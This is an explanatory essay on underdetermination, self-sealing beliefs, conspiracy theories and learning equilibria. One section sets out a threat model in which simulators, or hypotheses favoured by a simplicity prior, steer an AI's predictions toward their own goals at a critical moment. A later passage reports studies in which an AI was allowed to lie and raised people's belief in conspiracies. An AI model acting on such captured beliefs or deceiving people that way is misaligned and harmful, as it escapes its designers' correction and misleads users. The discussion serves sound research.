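Some theories that predict the same observations are hard to treat as one theory with superfluous parts added. Hendrik Lorentz's theory makes the same predictions as special relativity but includes an ether that is truly at rest. Bradley (2019), in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz*, argues against Norton that Lorentz's theory isn't just relativity with a superfluous part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that there is no general guarantee that a theory can be reformulated without its superfluous parts.

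If two theories are really the same theory, there is no false belief to correct. But theories with matching predictions can still describe different things. A simulation that its owners will shut down on Friday is different from a world that will go on, just as the heavy coin is different from the faulty machine.

### Evidence that a theory doesn't imply

Laudan and Leplin also attacked the second premise, that only a theory's observable consequences count. Singh (2022) explains one of their examples in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*. The theory of continental drift implies that every region once had a different climate, and also that the magnetism of old rocks should line up differently from that of newer rocks in the same region. Confirming the prediction about magnetism supports continental drift, and so also supports the claim about past climates, even though that claim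 implies nothing about magnetism. Two theories with the same observable consequences could therefore differ in support, because only one of them is part of a larger theory whose other predictions have been confirmed.

They added that a true consequence of a hypothesis may not support it at all. If coffee cures colds, someone with a cold who drinks it for several days will get better. But colds clear up anyway, so the recovery is no reason to believe that coffee cures them.

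Samir Okasha objected in 1997 that the argument about indirect support combines two incompatible principles of confirmation: that evidence for a claim also supports any theory that implies the claim, and that evidence for a theory supports everything the theory implies. If both were true, any evidence could support any claim. Rain on Monday supports the claim that it rained on Monday, so by the first principle it supports "it rained on Monday and the moon is made of cheese". By the second, it then supports the claim that the moon is made of cheese.

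Probabilities avoid this trap. Let H be the claim about past climates, and let R be a rival that implies the same observations about climate. Suppose that continental drift has a probability of 0.5 if H is true and is impossible if R is true. Suppose also that the magnetic pattern has a probability of 0.9 with drift and 0.3 without it. The probability of the pattern is then

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

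under H, and 0.3 under R. Finding the pattern doubles the odds of H against R, although neither of them implies it.

So Laudan and Leplin are right that two theories can share all their observable consequences and still differ in support. But H and R aren't observationally equivalent in the stricter sense that applies to learners, because they give the magnetic pattern different probabilities. Indirect evidence can't distinguish between hypotheses that are equivalent in that sense.

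Other critics of the second premise appeal to qualities such as simplicity and explanatory power. A Bayesian puts these in the prior, so they can favor one of two equivalent theories before any data come in. Tulodziecki doubts that such qualities settle many real disputes, even if they are signs of truth. A scientific controversy is usually serious because every side's theory has some of them.

### Theories nobody has thought of

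Kyle Stanford agrees that nobody has shown that most theories have exact equivalents, but he thinks scientists have a different reason to worry. A theory can have rivals no one has thought of yet that fit all the evidence collected so far, though a future experiment could rule them out.

Stanford argues from the history of science. Aristotle's mechanics gave way to Descartes's, then to Newton's and then to modern mechanics. He argues that in each case the evidence available when the older theory was dominant also supported the later ones well, but scientists hadn't yet conceived of them. He claims that this has happened repeatedly in nearly every field, and infers that our present theories probably also have well-supported alternatives that no one has conceived of.

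Stanford concedes that this evidence is fallible. A realist could answer that there are far more scientists now than in Newton's time, and that they search for alternatives more systematically. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, makes a more general objection. He agrees that one can always construct a rival that fits the same data, but sees no reason to regard it as equally well supported. Stanford's historical rivals are harder to dismiss in this way, because scientists eventually accepted them.

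Scientists who have not conceived of an alternative theory first have to think of it and add it to their list of hypotheses, as the learner that allowed only 0.25 and 0.75 for a fair coin would need to add 0.5. An ordinary experiment may then be enough to tell the alternative from the current theory, whereas no experiment can distinguish exact equivalents.

### A learner convinced that it lives in a simulation

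The simulation hypothesis is a modern version of the demon, and researchers have debated what would happen if an AI believed it. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky considers a distant superintelligence that runs many simulated copies of an AI on Earth. The AI on Earth can't tell that it isn't one of the copies. Suppose its goals refer to whatever causes its inputs, such as the programmers whose typing it detects. If it decides that the typing probably comes from the superintelligence, the superintelligence may be able to influence what the AI tries to do.

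Christiano (2015) divides the problem into two cases. In the weaker one, the AI makes a few mistakes because of its beliefs about simulations, and people correct each of them. In the stronger one, it is 99.999 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and could make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano agrees that this would be dire, but calls it a failure of learning, because after its hundredth wrong prediction of this kind, the AI should have learned the general principle that it isn't in a simulation.

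In a comment on Christiano's post, Yudkowsky asked whether the belief is an error at all. Simulating an early AI would take very little of a superintelligence's computing power, and the superintelligence might really create millions of copies. If our methods can remove only false beliefs, it can defeat them by creating those copies and making the belief true.

Whether ordinary learning can correct a belief depends on what the belief predicts. Suppose an AI is 99.999 percent confident that it is in a simulation, which means odds of 99,999 to 1. If it expects simulators to intervene visibly in half of all trials, and expects no interventions without simulators, each trial without an intervention halves the odds. If it instead expects nothing unusual until trial 1,000, uneventful trials before then leave the odds unchanged.

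| Quiet trials so far | Odds of a simulation if it predicts an intervention half the time | Odds if it predicts one only at trial 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99,999 to 1 | 99,999 to 1 |
| 10 | 98 to 1 | 99,999 to 1 |
| 17 | 1 to 1.3 | 99,999 to 1 |
| 100 | 1 to 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 99,999 to 1 |

Christiano is clearly right about the middle column. After 17 quiet trials, the AI should think a simulation of this kind is less than 50% likely, and an AI that was still convinced after 100 would be failing to learn from its evidence. Even if the odds started at 10²⁸ to 1 in favor of the simulation, they would fall below 1 to 1 after 94 trials.

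In the last column, the AI updated correctly, because both hypotheses predicted 100 quiet trials. If one hypothesis predicts with certainty that an intervention will come at trial 1,000 and none does, that single observation will eliminate it. More quiet trials before then won't weaken it.

The AI may also be unsure of the date. Suppose it gives a chance of 1/(n + 1) that the intervention will come later than day n. It then gives a probability of one half to the first day, but still gives some probability to dates far in the future. After n quiet days, the odds of a simulation are 99,999/(n + 1) to 1. They are still 990 to 1 after 100 days and about 27 to 1 after ten years. The AI keeps learning, but so slowly that the odds take about 274 years to become even. If it also believes that the simulators might never reveal themselves, quiet days can't remove that part of the belief.

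In Yudkowsky's scenario, even the original AI may be reasonable to believe that it is simulated. Suppose it knows that a million perfect copies of it exist and considers itself equally likely to be any of the 1,000,001 AIs. Its probability of being simulated is then 1,000,000/1,000,001. The original would be wrong to conclude that it is simulated, but all million copies that reason the same way would be right. If a method that taught the original to be sure it is real also worked on the copies, it would make every copy wrong. As long as the simulators keep the copies' experiences identical to the original's, no observation can show an AI which one it is.

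Christiano replied that the mistake lies in giving every observer the same prior probability of being oneself, and called this "a critical learning failure". The disagreement is then about the prior rather than the data, and an AI with a different prior might never become so confident. He also thought that describing such beliefs as true or false takes too much philosophy for granted.

### What simulation arguments assume

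The best-known argument that we might be simulated is Nick Bostrom's, from 2003. Future civilizations may be able to run vast numbers of simulations of people like their ancestors. If they do, simulated people with experiences broadly like ours will far outnumber unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated. A skeptic can reply that simulated people wouldn't be conscious, that the simulations would need too much computing power, or that civilizations tend to die out first or don't want to run them. David Chalmers, who defended a version of the argument in 2022, judged that even allowing for these replies, the probability that we are in a simulation is at least about 25 percent.

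Counting people isn't enough to support the argument, though it seems to start from ordinary facts and do just that. Suppose a man is looking at the scratched green kettle on his stove. On the ordinary view of history, he exists now and the simulations come later. No record of the kettle will survive, so none of the simulated people will see one quite like it. If that view is right, the man can tell from the kettle that he isn't one of them.

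This seems like cheating, since a simulated man could reason the same way about his own kettle and be wrong. To allow for that, the man must also consider the hypothesis that he and this kettle are both simulated. Both hypotheses predict what he sees, so how seriously he should take the second depends on how probable it was before he looked. The argument works only if he gives similar priors to worlds with similar structures. That assumption may be reasonable, but he couldn't learn it from the kettle.

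Another worry is that the simulation argument undermines its own evidence. We use what we know about computers, brains and physics to estimate how many simulations a civilization could run. If we are simulated, that knowledge comes only from inside the simulation, and the world outside may be quite different. Chalmers answers that the original argument still holds unless our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, and if it is, the most likely explanation is that we are in a simulation.

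The second half of this answer is open to doubt, since we could be badly wrong about computing power for more ordinary reasons, such as misjudging how much a brain needs. Jonathan Birch objected in 2013 that the argument is selectively skeptical, because it requires us to keep the part of our scientific picture in which simulations are common while giving up the part in which we live in the original world.

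Suppose someone gives a probability of 40 percent to being unsimulated in a world with many simulations, 59 percent to there being few simulations, and 1 percent to being simulated. If Bostrom's reasoning is right, they have to move the 40 percent to the other two possibilities. Moving all of it to being simulated would raise that probability to 41 percent. But they could also conclude that simulations must be rarer than the evidence suggested, move all of it to there being few simulations, and leave the probability of being simulated at 1 percent.

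### Does a simplicity prior favor simulators?

Giving the learner a prior that favors simple hypotheses might avoid these problems. The most general version is the Solomonoff prior, which covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, but researchers use it as an idealized model of learning. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent that can't be built, uses it to make predictions.

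Some researchers fear that this prior would favor simulators. A program that predicts a learner's data directly must contain the laws of physics and also specify where in the universe the learner's sensors are, which may take many bits. Another program could describe a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. If these beings wanted to influence the learner, they could work out what it observes and write the same data in a place that takes few bits to specify. They would match the true data until an important moment, then write data that served their goals.

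The outcome depends on which program is shorter, and nobody knows the real lengths. If the direct program takes 1,020 bits and the simulators' program 1,000, the prior favors the simulators by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If the lengths are swapped, it favors the direct program by the same margin.

There are reasons to doubt that the simulators would win in practice. They would have to reproduce the learner's observations inside their own universe, and a real learner has limited computing power, so any simulators in its hypotheses would have to be simpler than the learner. People who think about such arguments are also rarely convinced, and a clever AI might not be either. Those who take the danger seriously answer that simulators have little reason to target an ordinary person but good reason to target a powerful AI. They add that the simulation hypothesis might one day explain something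 that no other theory can, such as the exact values of certain physical constants. Unlike the mere possibility of a simulation, such an explanation would be evidence for one.

Christiano's defense of AIXI is that it "competes with every predictor", including those that reject the simulation argument. A short calculation makes this precise. Let w be the prior weight of a good predictor h. The learner's probability for the data D is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses, so it is at least as large as the part contributed by h:

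P(D) ≥ w × P(D | h).

Taking logarithms to base 2 and changing the signs gives

−log₂ P(D) ≤ −log₂ P(D | h) + log₂(1/w).

The left side is the learner's total loss on a standard measure of prediction error, and the first term on the right is the loss of h. So however long the learner runs, its loss exceeds that of h by at most log₂(1/w) bits. If w is 2⁻²⁰, that is 20 bits. When the learner gives a probability of one half to an outcome that h correctly predicts with certainty, it adds one bit to its loss, so it can do that at most 20 times. Being 99.999 percent sure of the wrong outcome adds almost 17 bits, so it can do that only once.

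The limit applies to prediction errors, not to the harm they cause, so simulators who waited for the right moment might need only one error. Christiano accepts that even the weaker version of the problem is dangerous, because the same error could occur in every prediction system at once and persist until a person steps in. An AI's designers would therefore have to ensure that a few errors can't do much damage, which he describes as a very hard constraint.

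## Beliefs that explain away contrary evidence

A belief can survive a failed prediction if its holder blames the failure on something else. After astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781, they found that it strayed from the orbit Newton's theory of gravity predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would explain this, and a year later astronomers observed the planet, Neptune.

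Le Verrier also tried this with Mercury. The planet's orbit itself rotates around the sun, slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, so he proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and he died convinced that it existed. But there is no such planet. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

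### Which assumption takes the blame

Using Newton's theory to predict the position of Uranus requires auxiliary assumptions, such as that astronomers know of every body large enough to affect its orbit noticeably. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, and that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". Duhem was writing about physics, but in 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs, even those about mathematics and logic. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis.

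Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, explains how a Bayesian would divide the blame. Let h be the central hypothesis, here Newton's law, and let a be the auxiliary assumption that no unknown planet is disturbing Uranus. The data d are the departures from the predicted orbit, which rule out h and a together. Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which assumes that the data do nothing else, because every other combination predicts them equally well. Learning d is then the same as learning that h and a aren't both true. Before the data came in, the probability of this was 1 − P(a | h) × P(h), and the part of it in which h is true had probability P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)). Dividing the second by the first gives

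P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h)).

Suppose astronomers are 90 percent sure of Newton's law, but think there is only an even chance that they know of every planet that matters. Then

P(h | d) = 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.45) = 0.82.

The law becomes slightly less probable, while the probability that there is no unknown planet falls from 0.5 to 0.09 (if that probability didn't initially depend on the law).

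Now suppose a woman gives even odds to a dowser's claim that his rod always dips over running water, and is 90 percent sure that water is running through the pipe under her lawn. He walks across the lawn and the rod doesn't dip. The probability that he can find water is now

P(h | d) = 0.5 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.45) = 0.09.

The dowser may say that someone must have turned the water off, but she had good reason to think that nobody had. In both examples, the central hypothesis h and the auxiliary assumption a had a joint probability of 0.45, which fell to zero when the prediction failed. The astronomers' less probable assumption was the auxiliary, while the dowser's was the central hypothesis.

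The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

new odds of h = old odds of h × (1 − P(a | h)).

Every rescue therefore lowers the odds of the belief, unless the believer was already certain that assumption a was false. The odds of Newton's law fell from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1. Three more failures, each blamed on a different assumption that had an even chance of being true, would lower them to about 1 to 1.8. The astronomers' confidence in the law would then have fallen from 90 percent to 36 percent.

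Contrary evidence barely weakens a belief if the believer already doubted the auxiliary assumption that connects the two, such as the assumption that a record is genuine. Suppose a man believes in a plot and thinks that, if it is real, there is a 99 percent chance that the plotters have faked any given record. Each record that contradicts him then lowers his odds that the plot is real by only 1 percent, so it takes 69 of them to halve the odds. If he thinks that a single cover-up would explain all the records, assuming it lowers his odds only once, however many records contradict him.

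All of these figures depend on Strevens's assumption that the data do nothing except rule out h and a together. If that isn't so, the odds must also be multiplied by

P(d | h is true and a is false) / P(d | h is false).

If an unknown planet had been only a hundredth as likely as a mistake in Newton's law to produce the observed departures, the law's probability would have fallen to 0.04 instead of 0.82. If a planet had been ten times as likely as a mistake to produce them, the failed prediction would have raised the law's probability to 0.98. Gershman, following Strevens, treats exceptions to the assumption as probably rare, but a scientist can't take for granted that the assumption holds in a particular case.

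Gershman also thinks that people are inclined to assume that contrary evidence has a good explanation that leaves their belief intact. They expect events to have a few powerful causes, so they take seriously only those alternatives to the auxiliary hypothesis *a* that predict the data almost perfectly. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was stopping it, rather than attributing the failures to chance. People who think like this can explain away a lot of contrary evidence without any wish to protect their beliefs.

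Testing the auxiliary hypothesis separately can show whether it is a good excuse. Le Verrier and Adams predicted where their planet should be, so other astronomers could look for it. The woman with the lawn can turn on a tap to see whether the water is running.

### The cost of fitting everything

Evidence can count against a hypothesis even if it fits whatever happens. Because the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one, a hypothesis that allows many outcomes can't give a high probability to each of them. It therefore becomes less probable relative to any rival that correctly predicts the outcome that occurs.

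Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row. If the coin has two heads, this result has a probability of 1. If a spirit decides every flip and is equally likely to want any of the 1,024 possible sequences, it has a probability of 1/1,024. Someone who believes in the spirit can say that it wanted heads, and could have explained any other sequence the same way. But the ten heads multiply the odds of the two-headed coin against the spirit by 1,024. A learner who considered only these two hypotheses and started out 99 percent sure of the spirit would now be about 91 percent sure that the coin has two heads.

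A single tails would have ruled out the two-headed coin hypothesis but not the spirit hypothesis. A vague hypothesis is hard to refute, but this helps it only if its more precise rivals turn out to be wrong. Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, call the preference for hypotheses that aren't too flexible "Bayesian Occam's razor" and cite a 2017 experiment in which people's intuitive judgments followed it.

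The believer could avoid the loss by saying that the spirit always wants heads. That hypothesis also gives ten heads a probability of 1, but only by making the same predictions as the two-headed coin hypothesis, so the flips can't distinguish between them.

Switching to this version after seeing the flips doesn't change the odds. Ten heads was only one of the 1,024 sequences the spirit might have wanted, so this version deserves only 1/1,024 of the spirit's prior probability. But someone who was sure before the flips that spirits always want heads doesn't have to make that reduction, and the flips can't correct that belief.

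### Are conspiracy theories self-sealing?

Conspiracy theories are the usual example of self-sealing beliefs, because people who plot in secret have a reason to hide or fake the evidence. Sunstein and Vermeule think this makes the theories particularly hard to challenge. The philosopher Brian Keeley was more forgiving in 1999. He argued that it isn't arbitrary to expect misleading evidence if somebody really is trying to mislead investigators.

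But Keeley also argued that as contrary evidence builds up, the believer has to suppose that more and more people and institutions are part of the plot, until the theory requires more distrust than anyone can accept. In Strevens's formula, supposing that each institution is dishonest means giving up another auxiliary assumption, which lowers the odds again.

A coherent learner can treat a rebuttal as further proof of a plot, as some believers do, only at a strange price. Its present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it might have after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose a woman is 60 percent sure of a plot, and 90 percent sure that an inquiry will find no sign of it. If a finding of no plot would raise her confidence to 62 percent, then a finding that there was a plot would have to lower it to 42 percent, because

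0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.6.

Hardly anyone would accept that. If she instead decides that a finding of no plot won't affect her confidence, then a finding that there was a plot can't affect it either.

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, argues that it is never rational to ignore all contrary evidence about a conspiracy. Napolitano calls a belief in a conspiracy a "conspiracy theory" only if no evidence the believer might normally come across would weaken it. Such a belief could be rational only if the believer were reasonably certain of the conspiracy, or if all the evidence were equally likely with or without it. Napolitano thinks that nobody can reasonably be certain of a secret plot, and that the second condition holds only for theories too general to predict anything in particular.

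Napolitano uses the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an example. The theory that somebody was secretly behind them and is hiding the truth fits whatever investigators find. A more specific theory is that government officials demolished the Twin Towers with a substance called nano-thermite. This theory predicts that investigators would find enough residue in the ruins, and they didn't. A believer can change the details after each failed prediction, but Napolitano considers this an improper response to the evidence.

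A conspiracy theory need not be as vague as a belief in a spirit that might want anything. A believer can copy every prediction of the official account and add that somebody is hiding the truth. Since both accounts then predict the same findings, no investigation can favor one over the other.

Poth and Dolega reply that resisting contrary evidence can be rational. After the 1972 break-in at the Watergate building, President Nixon's administration denied any involvement. People who suspected a conspiracy dismissed the denial as a lie, and tape recordings from Nixon's office later proved them right. Strevens calls it "glorious" when a belief is successfully rescued from contrary evidence like this, as Newton's theory of gravity was by the discovery of Neptune.

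He calls other rescues of a belief "desperate". Poth and Dolega imagine someone who believes that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. If shown a photograph of Gates getting vaccinated, this person might suppose that Gates bribed a nurse to inject salt water. But health workers have a good record of honesty, and there is hardly any evidence for the plot, so the photograph should lower the person's confidence in the plot more than their confidence in the nurse's honesty.

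The formula alone can't be used to distinguish a glorious rescue from a desperate one, because the result depends on the priors. Someone who starts out nearly certain of the plot and suspicious of nurses can apply the formula correctly and still be wrong. Poth and Dolega answer that priors should reflect how well each belief has done in the past. This is sensible, but people who disagree about a conspiracy often also disagree about whose records to trust. Poth and Dolega accept that many glorious rescues in science may have looked desperate at the time.

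Some philosophers, known as particularists, think that we should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. In reply to the charge that the theories are self-sealing, particularists distinguish three things it might mean:

- Believers resist contrary evidence to some degree. This is true, but scientists do it too, and it is often reasonable.
- Believers could always think of some excuse. This is true of every theory, though the excuses tend to make the whole story less probable.
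- Believers actually dismiss all contrary evidence, however implausible their excuses become. This would be irrational, but the evidence for it consists mostly of anecdotes about frustrating arguments.

Particularists say their critics show only that believers are stubborn, then wrongly conclude that nothing could persuade them. They add that believers sometimes have evidence of a cover-up. For example, a doctor who performed the autopsy on President Kennedy burned the first draft of his notes.

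Other philosophers think some general suspicion of conspiracy theories is justified. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them. *Genuine Generalism* (2025) goes further and defines conspiracy theories as theories undermined by the testimony of people in a better position to know.

The particularists and Napolitano disagree less than it seems. Both think it is irrational to dismiss all contrary evidence, and Napolitano's definition leaves open how many of the people we ordinarily call conspiracy theorists do this. Experiments can help answer that question.

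### Giving believers better evidence

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarized each theory in a sentence, and the participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Each participant then talked with the model for about eight minutes. For some of them, chosen at random, the model argued against the theory and responded to their evidence. The others discussed something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

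In the first experiment, which had 774 participants, average confidence fell by 21 percent among those whose theory the AI argued against and by 1 percent among the rest. In the second, it fell by 19 percent and 3 percent. The researchers found no significant rebound when they contacted the first group again after ten days and two months. Even people who rated their theory as extremely important to their worldview lost about 6 points more of confidence than the comparison group. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true. About 1 percent of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, and the AI did not significantly reduce their confidence in it.

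These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that conspiracy theorists in general dismiss all contrary evidence. But in the first experiment, only 27 percent of those whose theory the AI challenged ended up below 50 on the scale. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, so some participants may not have changed their minds at all.

Participants might have given up a piece of evidence while keeping the theory, much as astronomers gave up an assumption about the planets to keep Newton's law. Costello and colleagues tested this in *Just the Facts* with a version of the experiment in which participants rated a summary of their theory that left out the evidence they had cited. Their confidence still fell by 13.3 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version, a difference that could easily be chance. So they had become less sure of the theory itself.

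*Just the Facts* also replicated the main result. In its second experiment, confidence fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after an unrelated one. A single message from the AI, tailored to the participant, lowered confidence by 11.8 points, so most of the effect didn't require a conversation. In the first experiment, an AI told not to use facts or arguments lowered confidence by only 3.8 points.

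Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues also work when people think the AI is human. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, got similar results for theories with centuries of prejudice behind them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on all of these studies, so the studies are not independent replications.

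If the AI persuades people with facts, it should do worse when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The AI lowered confidence in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. In the Trump experiment, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait until more was known.

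The evidence for lasting effects on other beliefs was mixed. Two months later, participants who had discussed the first assassination attempt on Trump with the AI were less likely to think that most people would never learn the truth about a second attempt. But the conversations about Kirk had no significant effect on beliefs about a later church shooting in Michigan.

Arguments can move people away from the truth as well as toward it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it, with permission to lie. In the first experiment, arguing for the theory raised confidence in it by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered confidence by 12.1. When the AI then corrected its false claims, the people it had misled ended up less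 confident than they were at the start. In a later experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate information, and arguing for the theory raised confidence by just 4.6 points.

The people in these experiments had all signed up for paid surveys and stayed to hear the other side. Costello and colleagues doubt that many committed believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot, and those who avoid it don't have to explain away its evidence.

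## Beliefs that keep the learner from collecting contrary evidence

A woman who thinks the restaurant on her corner is bad won't eat there, so she won't find out if it is good.

Economists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine (1993) defined it for games in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player does what is best given their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while they all play this way. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes can be wrong, since nobody sees anything that contradicts them.

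The definition also fits a single learner that faces nature instead of other players. The learner takes the action it thinks best and correctly predicts the results. The woman may know exactly how good her cooking is, and she may even have considered that the restaurant might be excellent. But she can't learn how good the restaurant is by eating at home.

### Why the learner stops exploring

Esponda and Pouzo use a condition called weak identification to describe what such a learner knows. It holds if all the hypotheses that best fit the learner's data make the same predictions about every action the learner takes, so they are observationally equivalent on the data those actions produce. The hypotheses may still disagree about other actions, which full identification would rule out.

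Suppose that a learner's behavior has settled and weak identification holds. Repeating a familiar action can't change the learner's beliefs, because the hypotheses it still takes seriously all agree on how likely each result of that action is. The familiar action therefore offers only its immediate payoff. An unfamiliar action might also provide useful information, which can't lower the learner's expected payoff because the learner is free to ignore it. So if a learner that cares about the future still prefers the familiar action, it must expect that action's immediate payoff to be at least as good as the unfamiliar one's. Esponda and Pouzo conclude that in this state, a far-sighted learner behaves just like one that cares only about the next payoff.

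### Patience and the price of a mistake

A far-sighted learner may explore a great deal before it reaches that state. Suppose it must choose in every round between a safe option that always pays 0.5 and a risky one that pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The learner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the risky option succeeds at a rate of 0.8 and a 70 percent chance that it succeeds at a rate of only 0.1. It therefore expects one try to pay

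0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

A short-sighted learner never tries the risky option, because it estimates that option's success rate at 0.31, and the alternative is worth 0.5. If the risky option's true rate is 0.8, the learner misses the better option forever.

A more patient learner takes into account what it could do with the information. Let δ (delta) be its discount factor, which means that it values a payoff in the next round δ times as much as the same payoff now. Suppose that a single try would reveal the true rate. The learner could then keep whichever option was better, and would expect to earn 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59 per round from then on. Trying is worthwhile if

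0.31 × (1 − δ) + 0.59 × δ > 0.5,

which is true if δ is above about 0.68.

Patience helps here because the learner can go back to the safe option. Now suppose it believes that trying the other option once would commit it forever, with a 60 percent chance of earning nothing in every round and a 40 percent chance of earning 0.8. It expects 0.32 per round, which is less than the safe option's 0.5 however patient it is. It therefore never tries the other option, and if the danger is imaginary, it never finds out. The table expresses the value of each choice as a steady payoff per round.

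| Discount factor | Never trying | Trying, if it can go back | Trying, if it can't go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

Even without such a danger, a patient learner can give up too early. In practice, one try shows only a success or a failure, not the success rate. A learner with a discount factor of 0.9 would still try the risky option once. But a failure would lower the probability it assigns to the good rate from 30 percent to about 9 percent, and another try would no longer be worthwhile. If the true rate is 0.8, one in five such learners fails on the first try and never tries the option again.

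*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which the world may change after the learner has stopped trying an action. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though the learner at first thinks there is an even chance that it will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner should try the second action early on. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 percent sure that the action will never give a reward, and further tries aren't worth the lost reward. If the action starts giving rewards at step 200, the learner won't find out.

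### An overconfident worker

In these examples, the learner's hypotheses include the truth. Esponda and Pouzo also study misspecified learners, whose hypotheses don't. One of their examples is a worker whose output depends on ability, on effort and on how much each unit of the two produces. Suppose the worker's ability is really 1, but the worker is certain that it is 2. If a is effort and θ (theta) is the unknown return, then, apart from random noise,

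true output = (1 + a) × 1,

believed output = (2 + a) × θ.

Effort a costs the worker a²/2. An extra unit of effort therefore costs about a, and the worker believes it brings in θ, so the worker chooses a = θ. The true return is 1, so the best effort is 1.

Suppose the worker starts there. Output averages 2, but someone with an ability of 2 and an effort of 1 should produce 3θ, so the worker concludes that θ is only 0.667 and cuts effort to match. Output falls to 1.667, which the worker divides by 2.667 to get a new estimate of 0.625. If the worker keeps judging by recent output, this continues until the estimate and the effort agree:

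a = θ = (1 + a) / (2 + a).

The solution is a = θ = 0.618. The worker now forecasts an output of 2.618 × 0.618 = 1.618, which matches the true average, but earns 1.43 after the cost of effort instead of the 1.5 that the best effort would bring. The worker blames the job for disappointing results, works less, and moves further from the best effort. Esponda and Pouzo take the example from a model by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, who showed in 2018 that learning can be self-defeating in this way.

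Esponda and Pouzo call such a state a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The learner takes the best action given its beliefs, and it believes only those of its hypotheses that best fit the results of that action. The first half of the name refers to Berk's theorem that a learner whose hypotheses exclude the truth settles on the ones that fit best. If a single learner's hypotheses include the truth, the best-fitting ones predict exactly the same results as the truth for the actions it takes, so the state is also a self-confirming equilibrium.

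More varied data wouldn't be enough to correct this worker. Suppose the worker spends half the time at zero effort, where output averages 1, and half at an effort of 1, where it averages 2. The best-fitting value of θ is then 0.615, slightly further from the truth than before. Both forecasts, 1.23 and 1.85, would be wrong, but the worker never considers having a lower ability.

Being less certain wouldn't be enough either, because at an effort of 0.618, an ability of 2 with a return θ of 0.618 predicts the same output as an ability of 1 with a return of 1. A worker unsure about both would also have to vary effort. Output at zero effort is ability times θ, and one unit of effort adds θ, so average outputs of 1 at zero effort and 2 at one unit would show that ability and θ are both 1.

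Another of their examples is a buyer who doesn't realize that higher offers attract better goods. Suppose owners value their used cars at anywhere from $0 to $12,000, with all values equally likely, and the buyer values every car at $3,000 more than its owner does. If the buyer offers $2,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell, so the cars sold are worth $4,000 to the buyer on average. The buyer assumes this is the average for all cars, which would make $2,000 the best offer. But an offer of $3,000 would bring in cars worth $4,500 to the buyer on average and earn more overall.

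Misspecified learners don't always settle on one action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge either 2 or 10 and would sell 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist correctly thinks that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only lines that are too flat. After enough sales at the low price, the best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price, which would bring in 100 instead of 68. The monopolist raises the price, sells only 2 units, and eventually concludes that the low price is better. The only Berk–Nash equilibrium is a mixture in which the monopolist charges the high price one time in 36.

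### The river and the lightning

The Code of Hammurabi, a set of Babylonian laws, decided some accusations by making the accused jump into a river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law seems to be based on the belief that guilty people are more likely to drown than innocent ones.

In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), Fudenberg and Levine ask why anyone would need such an elaborate procedure. If people will believe that rivers can recognize the guilty, they might as well believe that lightning strikes criminals. That belief would deter crime without witnesses or judges.

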